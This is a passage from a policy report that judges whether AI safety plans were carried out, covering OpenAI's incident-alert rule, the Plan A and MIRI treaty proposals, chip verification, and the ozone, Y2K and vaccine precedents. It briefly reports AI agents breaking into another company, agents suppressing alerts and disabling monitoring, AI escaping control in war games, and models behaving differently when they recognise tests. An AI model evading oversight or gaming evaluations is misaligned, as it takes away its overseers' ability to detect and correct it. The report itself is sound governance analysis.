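A registry of plans would help only if people could carry them out. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for cleaning up huge oil spills, evacuating the area around a nuclear power station and recovering from nuclear war. He called them fantasy documents. The planners had little or no experience of controlling such events, but their plans reassured regulators and the public that somebody could control them. Clarke did not think the planners were necessarily lying, since an organisation can come to believe its own plan.

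In its plan for Prince William Sound in Alaska, the oil industry promised to get equipment to a large spill in about five hours. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground there in March 1989, the barge meant to carry the equipment was out of service. The barge took more than twelve hours to arrive, and crews recovered only a small part of the oil.

OpenAI's safety framework does not fully deserve Clarke's label, because a finding under it led to a real pause. But the framework left a gap in the area where the trouble started. OpenAI concedes that it had not monitored every training run and test in which models used tools.

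OpenAI's new rule for emergencies is closer to the Alaskan plan. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging dangerous behaviour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the activity. In July, about eight days passed between the start of the break-in and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. The rule would be a great improvement, but it works only if the alarm goes off. Boone writes that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If agents can switch off the alarm, it may be unavailable when needed, like a barge in the repair yard.

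An important difference is that OpenAI found the weakness and published it. It also says it tests its defences continuously against simulated attacks. A better test of the whole rule would be for an outside assessor to stage a harmless escape, without warning the people on duty, and time how long they took to stop it.

California has a working channel through which developers can submit reports in confidence, but the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is a fair reading of the law, and it means the state had promised less than people may have thought. A resident could reasonably have assumed that developers would use the channel to report AI agents breaking into another company.

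Plans for several companies to act together are mostly too thin to count as fantasy documents. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, have agreed to share information about threats and dangerous capabilities, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how they were using the agreement. In May 2026 the Forum published a brief on incident reporting and response that offered only preliminary recommendations, but it was not falsely reassuring, because it admitted how much was unsettled. Mengesha's description therefore fits joint action better than Clarke's, since the industry lacks a plan. Clarke's warning applies to how companies might fill that gap, because a registry that rewarded them for well-written but unrehearsed plans could lead them to produce many fantasy documents.

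### The five questions

1. **What did the plan need?** A fast, coordinated response to a serious but survivable incident, strong enough to make a worse one unlikely.
2. **Who had to act?** The developer whose models caused the incident, its competitors, and governments with the power to compel them.
3. **By when?** Before a worse incident. Plans rarely give a date, but Amodei's September warning about a more capable swarm of agents implies some time between March and September 2027.
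4. **What arrived?** OpenAI disclosed its role ten days after the break-in began, then paused some training for two weeks and tightened its safeguards. Other developers reported similar incidents. California issued a subpoena and filed a lawsuit that is still open. This is weakened delivery, since the fast steps were voluntary and mostly separate, and the binding ones were slow.
5. **What took its place?** Each company's own safeguards, an outside investigation whose scope OpenAI set, and a voluntary accord.

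## An international agreement to slow AI development

A lawsuit in California or a pause at OpenAI does not slow a developer in China. If American companies stop while Chinese ones continue, the Americans lose their lead and the danger may move to another country. Some safety plans therefore depend on the American and Chinese governments agreeing to slow down together. Such an agreement is probably the hardest intervention to obtain, because two rivals have to consent to it and each needs a way to catch the other cheating.

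### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is the most detailed proposal of this kind. It is written as a year-by-year story that runs to 2040. In the story, the US government makes good decisions, while other governments behave as the authors think they would in reality, including cheating when it benefits them. An international deal delays superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. The authors call the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction".

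The table lists the main steps. It is based on *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, and on *Executive summary*, an unofficial guide to it.

| When | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 2028 | AI dominates the US presidential election |
| 2029 | The president proposes joint regulation of AI, and China agrees |
| Soon afterwards | Both countries declare their AI chips, and the whole world pauses new training runs |
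| After long negotiations | Training resumes in monitored data centres, and developers publish their research |
| Early 2030s | The two governments raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities in step |
| Mid-2030s | Progress stops at about the level of the best human experts, and AI systems of that level work on alignment |
| About 2040 | Superintelligence follows, if researchers are confident that they have solved alignment |

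Verification starts with the chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors could record where each new chip goes. They could find most existing chips through sales records and the enormous electricity use of large data centres. The paper estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 15,000 of every million unaccounted for. The traced chips would move to licensed data centres that both countries could inspect.

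Inspectors would then have to check what the chips are doing. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes one method. Devices called network taps record the data passing between chips, and inspectors re-run a random sample of the recorded work on isolated machines to see whether it matches what the operator declared. The sample can be small, because if 1% of the records were false, a check of 300 would find at least one false record about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Scott Alexander expects suitable equipment to take a year or two to develop. The initial cost would be in the single-digit billions of dollars, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote Plan A.

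Data centres that train models would publish records of their work, while those that serve customers would keep users' conversations private. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly inspections, because a company could do as it liked between visits.

The plan assumes that China will hide whatever chips it can. The plan calculates that a secret project using the untraced 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a dangerous level. Kokotajlo adds that if such a small project could build superintelligence in two years, the leading companies, which have far more chips, would do it within months without a deal. This is a good argument against racing, but the deal would still fail if a small project could move that fast.

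The deal could also collapse after the United States and China have built many more data centres, which would let them race faster than before. Plan A therefore gives each country a way to destroy the other's new chips. The chips might stop working unless the rival government regularly sent them a code. China might also build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States might build its own in Mongolia, so that the rival could seize them with less risk of a world war. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes a reader who cannot imagine Canadian voters allowing this, and Kokotajlo suggests picking a more willing country.

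*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the more serious objection that the plan has almost no procedure for the two governments to decide what AI companies may do. The governments can watch each other's data centres and threaten to destroy them, but they have to agree each time they raise the limit on what is allowed. A dispute over one training run could leave them with no options between complaining and destroying both countries' new chips.

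### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI researchers had published a stricter proposal in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, while people continued to use existing AI. The main steps, in the order in which they depend on one another, are:

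1. The United States and China form a coalition, run it through an executive council and bring in nearly every other country.
2. Intelligence and law enforcement agencies find existing AI chips, using supply records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. Governments move the chips to monitored facilities and track all new ones.
3. Members ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither.
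4. Members ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Inspectors check this partly by interviewing researchers.
5. Members put pressure on countries that refuse to comply, for instance with sanctions, and disrupt their projects if necessary.

The ceiling on computation is low. It is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a model carries systemic risk, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times what the ceiling allows.

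The agreement has no starting date. The text is meant to be ready for when leaders have the political will to accept its burdens, which, according to the proposal, they do not yet have. The proposal's assessment is that the agreement would work technically if governments adopted it today, but that better algorithms or a wider spread of chips could make it impossible to verify. Nobody knows when that point would come.

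Plan A would require developers to publish their research, so that outsiders can spot dangerous methods and safety researchers can learn from one another. MIRI's proposal would instead ban much of this research, because a sufficiently efficient algorithm could make a dangerous AI trainable on a few hidden chips. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought publication would speed up the discovery of such an algorithm. Defenders of Plan A replied that the plan is also meant to slow progress in algorithms, and that forbidding researchers to talk would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

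They also disagree about how long a treaty can last. The AI Futures Project fears that a complete halt would collapse within a decade or so, so it wants to use the time before then to build AI systems that can help with alignment. Nate Soares of MIRI expects that humans and AI systems working together on alignment would settle on wrong answers. He sees some value in Plan A because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut down AI development, though in 2022 he doubted that warning shots would change much.

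### The authors' own odds

Plan A gives its proposal, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%. Together, these figures imply a 4–17% chance that governments adopt the plan and it works. Plan A therefore doesn't assume that governments will adopt its proposal, but recommends it on the grounds that the alternatives are worse and that advocacy could improve its odds.

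Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that China's leaders probably do not take loss of control very seriously and believe that time is on their side. He thinks they may change their minds if they conclude that they cannot catch up. The United States may be even harder to persuade, because it is ahead. The authors also expect strong opposition from the leading AI companies.

His team has run about 100 war games in which people play governments and companies during the development of advanced AI. The American and Chinese players agreed to a drastic shutdown in quite a few of them, though not in most. They usually agreed too late, for instance after a superintelligent AI had escaped control. War games are weak evidence about real governments, but these suggest that governments agreeing too late is a greater danger to this plan than governments never agreeing.

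### Three precedents from arms control

Governments have tried to control dangerous technologies by treaty before. The table shows how long three of these efforts took, counting the later attempt to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention separately.

| Negotiation | Start | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan for atomic energy | June 1946 | Deadlock by the end of the year | No agreement |
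| Biological Weapons Convention | August 1968 | In force in March 1975, without inspections | 6 years 7 months |
| Inspections for that convention | January 1995 | The United States rejected the draft in July 2001 | No agreement after 6 years 6 months |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | November 1981 | In force in June 1988, with inspections | 6 years 6 months |

Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear activity. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto over punishments for violations. The commission approved the plan by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and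 the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The Biological Weapons Convention secured a ban on biological weapons but had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Inspections are difficult because the equipment that grows microbes for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. When the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol in 2001, it argued that the inspections would not catch cheats and would expose its biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The talks collapsed, and the convention still has no inspection system.

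The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet delegates walked out of the negotiations in 1983, but talks resumed in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. He accepted the kind of on-site inspection that earlier Soviet leaders had resisted. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles in three years, and inspections continued for another ten. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

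A change of leader made the INF Treaty possible, but the treaty's terms also made it easier to verify. It completely banned the missiles it covered, so any that an inspector found was a violation. Both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so neither could gain much by hiding a few missiles. Inspectors did face a version of the problem that defeated the biological talks, because a factory at Votkinsk made a permitted missile with a stage that looked like part of a banned one. American inspectors dealt with this by watching the factory's gates for almost thirteen years.

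An AI agreement would have something in common with all three. Large data centres are easy to find and count, as missiles were. But the same chips can serve customers or train a new model, and their owners have trade secrets to protect, as drug companies did in 2001. China would also have to accept controls while it was behind, as the Soviet Union refused to do in 1946, though Plan A offers it American research in return. A successful cheat might gain more with AI than in any of the three earlier cases, so inspectors would need to miss much less.

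An AI agreement negotiated at the pace of these talks could come too late. If negotiations began in January 2029 and took six and a half years, an agreement would take effect in mid-2035, five years after Plan A expects superintelligence without one. Governments can move faster in a crisis. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on a partial ban on nuclear tests in under two weeks. But they had been discussing a ban for years, and they reached agreement partly by leaving out underground tests, which would have required inspections. An AI agreement could not save time by avoiding verification, because neither side would trust an agreement without it.

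Kokotajlo's favourite precedent is the US-Soviet alliance after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. The two countries distrusted each other but coordinated constantly because they had a common enemy. He argues that AI could have a similar effect, since a country may lose control of its own AI, whereas its nuclear weapons are very unlikely to go off by accident. The comparison works only if leaders in both countries come to believe this danger is real before they lose control.

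### A letter from inside the companies

*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that AI company employees published in July 2026, now has 1,386 signatures. It asks the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as companies automate AI research. It says each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone.

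The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who once led OpenAI's Superalignment team, also signed. Sutskever said that pacing works only if it is international, and that doing it badly could make things worse. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said the world may at some point need to pace AI development.

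The letter asks for the means to slow AI development, but not for a slowdown itself. This probably helped it attract people who disagree about when to use those means. A government could therefore grant the whole request, for example by funding research on network taps, without delaying any model. Such research would still be useful, because Plan A needs this equipment before a deal can start.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

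Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in September 2026. By China's account, Xi said the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026)). The two sides agreed to set up what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)). They also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026)).

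The incident channel could be valuable. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face took days to connect their evidence about the same break-in, and two rival governments would have far more reason to suspect each other. But a channel for reporting accidents doesn't require either country to train fewer models, and the two countries were still far from an agreement that would. On 19 November, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that the two leaders had agreed on their first formal channel for AI incidents, but that Trump opposed the kind of rules that both Plan A and MIRI's draft require.

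Kokotajlo points out that positions can change quickly. The Trump administration used to oppose almost all AI regulation, but in June it used export controls against Anthropic's newest models. Since this was one government's decision about one company, it is better evidence that the US could introduce rules suddenly than that countries could suddenly agree on a treaty.

### Starting with American rules

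Kokotajlo now thinks Plan A should have begun with domestic regulation. He was partly persuaded by Richard Ngo, a critic who helped improve the plan and objected to its emphasis on a race with China. Many Americans already want strict rules regardless of what other countries do. A US slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese developers copy American methods and train their models on the outputs of American ones.

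The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes four measures, starting with the simplest:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies would use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none to train new models.
- **Fixed shares of computing power.** At least 70% would serve customers and 25% would go to safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable.
- **A limit on AI in AI research.** Companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The government would choose either this or the fixed shares.
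- **A limit on risk.** Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company, which would have to stay below a maximum such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

The second measure deals with a weakness in OpenAI's 2023 pledge, which let the company decide what counted as safety work. Companies would have to publish most of the research done with the 25%. If a company used that share to improve its models, it would pay for the work and give the results to its competitors. The third measure is a waiting period like the one Amodei proposed, but it lasts nine months instead of two or three.

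The AI Futures Project estimates that such rules could gain a year at most before China caught up. Scher and colleagues estimate that a US pause would gain about six months. The estimates differ mainly because the AI Futures Project expects China to slow down when it has less American work to copy. By contrast, the group thinks an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

This is its main disagreement with Amodei, who puts coordination among democracies before a global agreement and thinks even an extra year or two would help greatly. Anthropic has also argued for strict chip export controls to keep America ahead. An example from the AI Futures Project shows why Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years and probably a treaty. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the combined risk would be about 42%.

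Who is right depends mostly on how hard alignment is, which nobody knows. American rules might be enough if it takes one more year of work, but if it takes ten, the time they provide would run out long before researchers finished. Even on the AI Futures Project's estimate, American rules would provide only the lower end of what Amodei asks for, so his target may also require China's cooperation.

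The two sides disagree less about export controls than they seem to. Plan A would give up America's lead in algorithms, which Anthropic wants to protect. But Kokotajlo says the United States should either enforce its chip controls or repeal them, because smuggling could ruin a deal that both governments wanted. If China's government does not know where smuggled chips are, it cannot prove it is complying.

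The AI Futures Project's rough figures can also show how much domestic rules would matter if a deal remained unlikely. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 85% with a deal, 60% with well-run American rules alone and 25% with neither. The table gives the overall chance.

| Chance of a deal | No American rules as a fallback | American rules as a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 61% |
| 20% | 37% | 65% |

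Raising the odds of a deal from 5% to 20% adds nine percentage points if there is no fallback, while having the fallback adds at least 28. The exact figures are unreliable, since the group offered the 60% and 25% only as examples. The 60% also depends on a system of risk assessment that the group says would be difficult to run well, and Congress has not passed even a simpler law. Still, the comparison supports starting with American rules, which need no foreign consent, would be useful if the talks failed, and would give inspectors practice before a deal was reached.

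### The five questions

1. **What did the plan need?** A verified agreement to limit the training of more capable AI, lasting about a decade under Plan A and potentially several decades under MIRI's draft.
2. **Who had to act?** The American and Chinese governments first, then chipmakers, AI developers and most other countries.
3. **By when?** Plan A needs a deal in 2029, a year before it expects superintelligence without one. MIRI's draft has no date, but its authors warn that verification may become impossible if governments wait too long.
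4. **What arrived?** By 6 December 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. They had not agreed to any limit on AI development. Plan A's deadline is still more than two years away, so its deal is undelivered but not yet late.
5. **What took its place?** The United States relied on export controls and its lead over China, while a few American companies delayed their own work by weeks.

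## The ozone treaty, the Year 2000 repairs and the COVID-19 vaccines

Governments and companies have sometimes done hard things in time, although the AI record so far makes an agreement between Washington and Beijing look unlikely. In 1987 governments agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. By the end of 1999 governments and companies had repaired most of the world's important computer systems against the Year 2000 date fault, and in 2020 they developed COVID-19 vaccines in less than a year. These cases were picked because they succeeded, so they can show what helps institutions deliver but not how often they do.

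### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer protects people from ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer.

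The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but a worldwide agreement took much longer. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed countries to cooperate on research but set no limits. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica dropped severely each spring. Negotiations on limits began in December 1986, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, thirteen years after the original hypothesis. The treaty took effect on 1 January 1989.

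Governments signed the ozone treaty before scientists agreed on the cause of the Antarctic hole. The aircraft measurements that firmly tied the hole to chlorine became public two weeks later. At first, the treaty required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. In 1990 its members decided to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010. Every member of the United Nations has now ratified the treaty.

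In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) compares the ozone treaty with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement, which he considers a failure. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that CFCs and greenhouse gases both stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, and that no country can solve ozone depletion or climate change alone. Barrett attributes much of the difference in results to the incentives in the treaties.

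One incentive to join the ozone treaty was the threat of a ban on trade with non-members in CFCs and products containing them. A country loses little trade by staying out of a treaty with few members, but each new member shrinks the market left to those outside. The threat was credible because members would benefit from carrying it out. Without a ban, CFC production could have moved to countries outside the treaty and undone the cuts. According to Barrett, members never had to impose the ban.

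Kyoto's main penalty was much weaker. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the country's limit for that period needed its government's consent, so the government could insist on a looser limit that cancelled out the penalty.

Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries also paid into a fund from 1990 that covered poorer countries' costs of compliance. They had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. India had been planning to make more CFCs and at first refused to join. It joined in 1992, after its potential export market had shrunk and the fund had promised to help, as Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* recounts.

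The industry was easier to persuade than most. A few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, produced about a quarter of the world's supply. Barrett notes that they were also best placed to develop replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market as it closed the old one. Replacements for the CFCs in refrigerators were not yet on sale in 1987. DuPont had wound down its research on them in the early 1980s, when it saw no demand for a more expensive chemical. Governments can therefore act before a substitute is ready, provided somebody knows roughly how to make it.

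Barrett calls the starting conditions "unusually favourable" because the replacements were cheap compared with the harm from ozone loss. He also thinks that the problem looks easy only in hindsight and that a badly designed treaty could have failed.

The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The Antarctic hole still opens every year, and scientists expect a full recovery there in about 2066. Around 2013, factories in eastern China began releasing a banned CFC. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan detected it in the air, and the emissions fell after scientists exposed them.

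### The Year 2000 repairs

For decades, programmers saved computer memory by storing only the last two digits of a year. Many systems would therefore read 2000 as 1900. A system that calculates the age of a child born in 1995 by subtracting 95 from 00 gets minus 95. Payroll software at an opera house in Berlin treated a child born that year as 95 years old and denied the parents a family subsidy. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Thomas (2017) gives this and many other examples. He led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on the problem.

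Companies could test for the fault by setting their clocks forward. When Chrysler did this at a car plant in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out. To make repairs, companies had to list every system, find the faulty dates, correct them and test the result. Some programmers expanded years to four digits. Others used a cheaper method called windowing, which only postponed the fault. A program might read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and every other number as a year in the 1900s, so the fault would return in 2020.

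Nobody could move the deadline of 31 December 1999, and companies faced outside pressure to meet it. By 1997 most audit firms had warned their clients that they could not approve accounts in the usual way without proof that critical systems would keep working. Visa prepared to fine banks whose systems rejected cards that expired in 2000. In 1998 Congress limited the legal liability of companies that shared information about the Year 2000 fault in good faith.

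*Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a February 1999 report by a special US Senate committee, concluded that most affected industries had started too late. It also compared companies reporting on their own progress to students grading their own tests. Ten months later, the date change caused only minor disruption.

Late starters caught up partly because the work became much cheaper. Thomas reports that repairing business software cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996, and that people expected the price to pass $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Instead, automated tools cut it to a few cents. Thousands of organisations had to act, but most could repair their own systems without waiting for anyone's consent, whereas one refusal could hold up everything else in the Oakland jobs programme.

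### Was the Year 2000 effort needed?

The United States spent an estimated $100 billion on the fault. Worldwide estimates range from $300 billion to $500 billion, though Thomas warns that they rest on little evidence. Quiggin (2005) argues in *The Y2K scare* that most of this money was wasted. Italy's official body for the problem did not meet until February 1999, yet Italy had no serious failures. Small businesses that had done nothing also reopened in January with few problems. Quiggin would have repaired the most critical systems in advance and fixed the others if they failed.

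Defenders of the spending had tried to explain such cases soon after the date change. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argued that developing countries, Russia and eastern Europe depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed. That does not explain Italy, which had plenty of computers. The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), offers better explanations. Late starters used tools and experience that other countries had already paid for, multinational companies repaired their foreign branches, and many organisations did more work in the last two months than observers had realised. Some organisations set their clocks back, which hid the fault for a while.

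Quiggin finds this hard to reconcile with the official claim that people had to check vast numbers of devices individually. He also asks why Australia did not wait and copy other countries, as Italy did. One country could have done that, but if every country had waited, nobody would have developed the tools.

Spending figures make the comparison less stark. Thomas quotes estimates of $195 per telephone line for the United States in 1999 and $97 for Italy, using lines as a rough measure of how much technology a country had. Italy therefore spent a substantial amount, but it managed with about half as much per line as the United States.

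The danger from embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts and pumps, was greatly exaggerated. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2–3% of them to fail. In tests in the last quarter of 1999, the failure rate was 0.001%, which is 2,000 to 3,000 times lower.

The Senate committee judged the spending justified, but it had urged organisations to act for almost two years. A House panel agreed, reasoning that private companies would not have spent so much without need, according to Computerworld's *Congress: Fed Y2K Spending Was Justified* (2000). Quiggin's account of managers' motives weakens that inference. A manager who overspent could say that the repairs had worked, while one who spent too little might be sued after any failure. Quiggin had an interest too, because he had publicly doubted the danger before 2000.

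Some of the Year 2000 repairs were clearly necessary. One hospital system that nobody had repaired properly miscalculated women's ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. But much of the money probably bought little safety, and the more the danger was exaggerated, the less we can credit the repairs for the quiet New Year. The episode is still good evidence that thousands of organisations can spend heavily and finish on time when they expect to be blamed for failing.

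### The COVID-19 vaccines

Developing a vaccine has usually taken more than ten years, according to *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*, a review of the COVID-19 effort. Researchers in China published the new coronavirus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020. Within two days, scientists at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on a vaccine design, and the first volunteer received the vaccine by 16 March (*The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*). The US regulator authorised a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 11 December, eleven months after the sequence was published, and Moderna's a week later.

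The design took two days because much of the science already existed. Both vaccines use messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for the body's cells to make a harmless piece of the virus so that the immune system learns to recognise it. Researchers had worked on mRNA for about thirty years, and pandemic funding could not have replaced that work in 2020. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter mRNA so that it provoked less inflammation, and scientists had learned from work on MERS, an earlier coronavirus, how to keep the relevant protein in the right shape. Before the pandemic the US government had invested about $337 million in this research, roughly 1% of what it had spent on mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 by March 2022.

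The money did save time in testing and manufacturing. In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed, which aimed to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. Companies normally finish their trials before they build up production, because doses of a failed vaccine are worthless. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports in *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) that companies instead started large-scale manufacturing during the trials, in some cases with the government bearing the financial risk. They also combined or overlapped some trial phases, but still checked safety in small groups before starting the largest trials.

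Advance purchases removed a different risk, that a company would develop a successful vaccine and find too few buyers. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* explains that the government agreed to pay Pfizer $2 billion for 100 million doses once the company had a working vaccine. If the vaccine had failed, Pfizer would have received nothing under that contract.

Operation Warp Speed supported six vaccines based on three technologies, so it did not depend on any one of them. If each had a 30% chance of success by the deadline (an invented figure) and the chances were independent, the chance that all six would succeed would be 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%, but the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. Each additional candidate improved the odds, unlike the additional agreements in Oakland, which lowered them. Three of the six vaccines had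 authorisation by late March 2021, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Vaccines* (2021).

Supplying the doses went more slowly than developing the vaccines. By 31 January 2021 companies had released 63.7 million of the 300 million doses. Poorer countries waited much longer. COVAX, an international programme to share vaccines fairly, planned to distribute two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered 957 million. One participant quoted in *Shared health governance, mutual collective accountability, and transparency in COVAX* admitted that it "has not been a big success". By December 2021 people worldwide had received 9.72 billion doses, of which only 73 million, or 0.75%, went to low-income countries.

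*COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity* mainly attributes unequal access to vaccines to the contracts that rich countries signed directly with manufacturers. The advance purchases that helped to create the vaccines also gave their buyers priority for doses. COVAX made its position worse by relying on one Indian supplier for nearly three-quarters of its initial doses. *Outlook of pandemic preparedness in a post-COVID-19 world* reports that COVAX lost 90 million expected doses when India banned exports during its own outbreak in March 2021.

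### The five questions

| Question | Ozone treaty | Year 2000 repairs | COVID-19 vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the plan need? | A worldwide end to CFC production | Correct dates in every important computer system | A safe, effective vaccine and enough doses for the world |
| Who had to act? | Governments and a few chemical companies | Companies and public agencies, each for its own systems | Drug companies, regulators and governments as buyers |
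| By when? | Before ozone loss became severe, with no exact date | 31 December 1999 | First US doses by January 2021, and two billion COVAX doses by the end of that year |
| What arrived? | Limits from 1989, which members later strengthened | Most repairs on time, probably at needless expense | First US doses on time, mass production late, and less than half of COVAX's doses |
| What took its place? | National bans on CFC sprays before the treaty | Standby staff, manual operation and clocks set back | Restrictions on daily life, and donated doses for some poorer countries |

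### Which of these conditions exist for AI?

The table compares the conditions that helped in each case with the position of advanced AI in December 2026.

| Condition | Ozone treaty | Year 2000 repairs | COVID-19 vaccines | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few organisations could deliver most of it | Yes | No, but each could act alone | Yes, for the first doses | Yes, for now |
| Someone knew roughly how to do it | Yes | Yes | Yes | For some safeguards |
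| Those who had to act would gain from it | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| People agreed on how to check success | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| A date or visible harm created urgency | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |

AI development is about as concentrated as CFC production was. A handful of companies train the most capable models, and only a few factories make the chips they need. Access to chips could in principle be an incentive to cooperate, as access to trade was under the Montreal Protocol, and the United States already controls chip exports. But any country could escape the Montreal trade ban by joining the treaty, while American export controls are meant to keep China behind and offer it no similar way out. The concentration also may not last, because a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back.

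AI companies have a weaker financial reason to cooperate than DuPont had. A developer that stops training can keep selling its existing models, but it will lose customers to any rival that carries on. Companies have a stronger incentive to adopt a safeguard when it lets them keep selling their product, which may be why Anthropic put its ASL-3 protections in place. Auditors and courts might add some of the pressure they applied before 2000. California is already suing OpenAI, and six companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of December. But an auditor in 1999 could withhold approval of a company's accounts, and the accord gives AI auditors no similar power.

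Success is also harder to check in AI safety. Chrysler could test its Year 2000 repairs by setting a clock forward, and Pfizer could compare infections among people given its vaccine and people given a placebo. But an AI model may recognise an alignment test and behave differently. AI companies can meet their goals when a clear comparison exists. Anthropic, for example, met its jailbreak-finding goal 87 days early. Compliance with an AI treaty would also be harder to check than compliance with the ozone treaty, because a secret training run does not release a gas that a station in another country can detect.

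AI has no deadline as certain as 1 January 2000. Amodei expects his "country of geniuses" between mid-2027 and mid-2028, Plan A predicts superintelligence in 2030 without a deal, and others can always name a later year. The July break-in alarmed companies and governments but injured nobody. The ozone treaty is some reason for hope, since governments signed it while the cause of the Antarctic hole was still in dispute.

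The ozone treaty was also the only one of the three that required companies to give up a profitable product, and it took the longest. In the other two efforts, companies were asked to build or repair something, and were rewarded if they did or threatened if they did not. A government could use the same approach for interpretability by promising to buy an audit tool that finds a set share of planted flaws in a blind test. A halt to training is more like the end of CFCs. If governments took as long to agree on a halt as they did on the ozone treaty, counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, they would sign a treaty in early 2036. The formal talks on CFC limits took only nine months of the thirteen years, so an AI treaty could come much sooner if researchers had a way to verify compliance before the talks began.

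## What the cases have in common and what odds they support

Several of the ten cases contain more than one required action, often with different outcomes. For example, the EU's duties for general-purpose models began on schedule, but its duties for high-risk systems were delayed. Each action therefore has its own row in the table, with answers to the five questions. The last column shows whether the action had been delivered by 6 December 2026, and "open" means the deadline has not passed.

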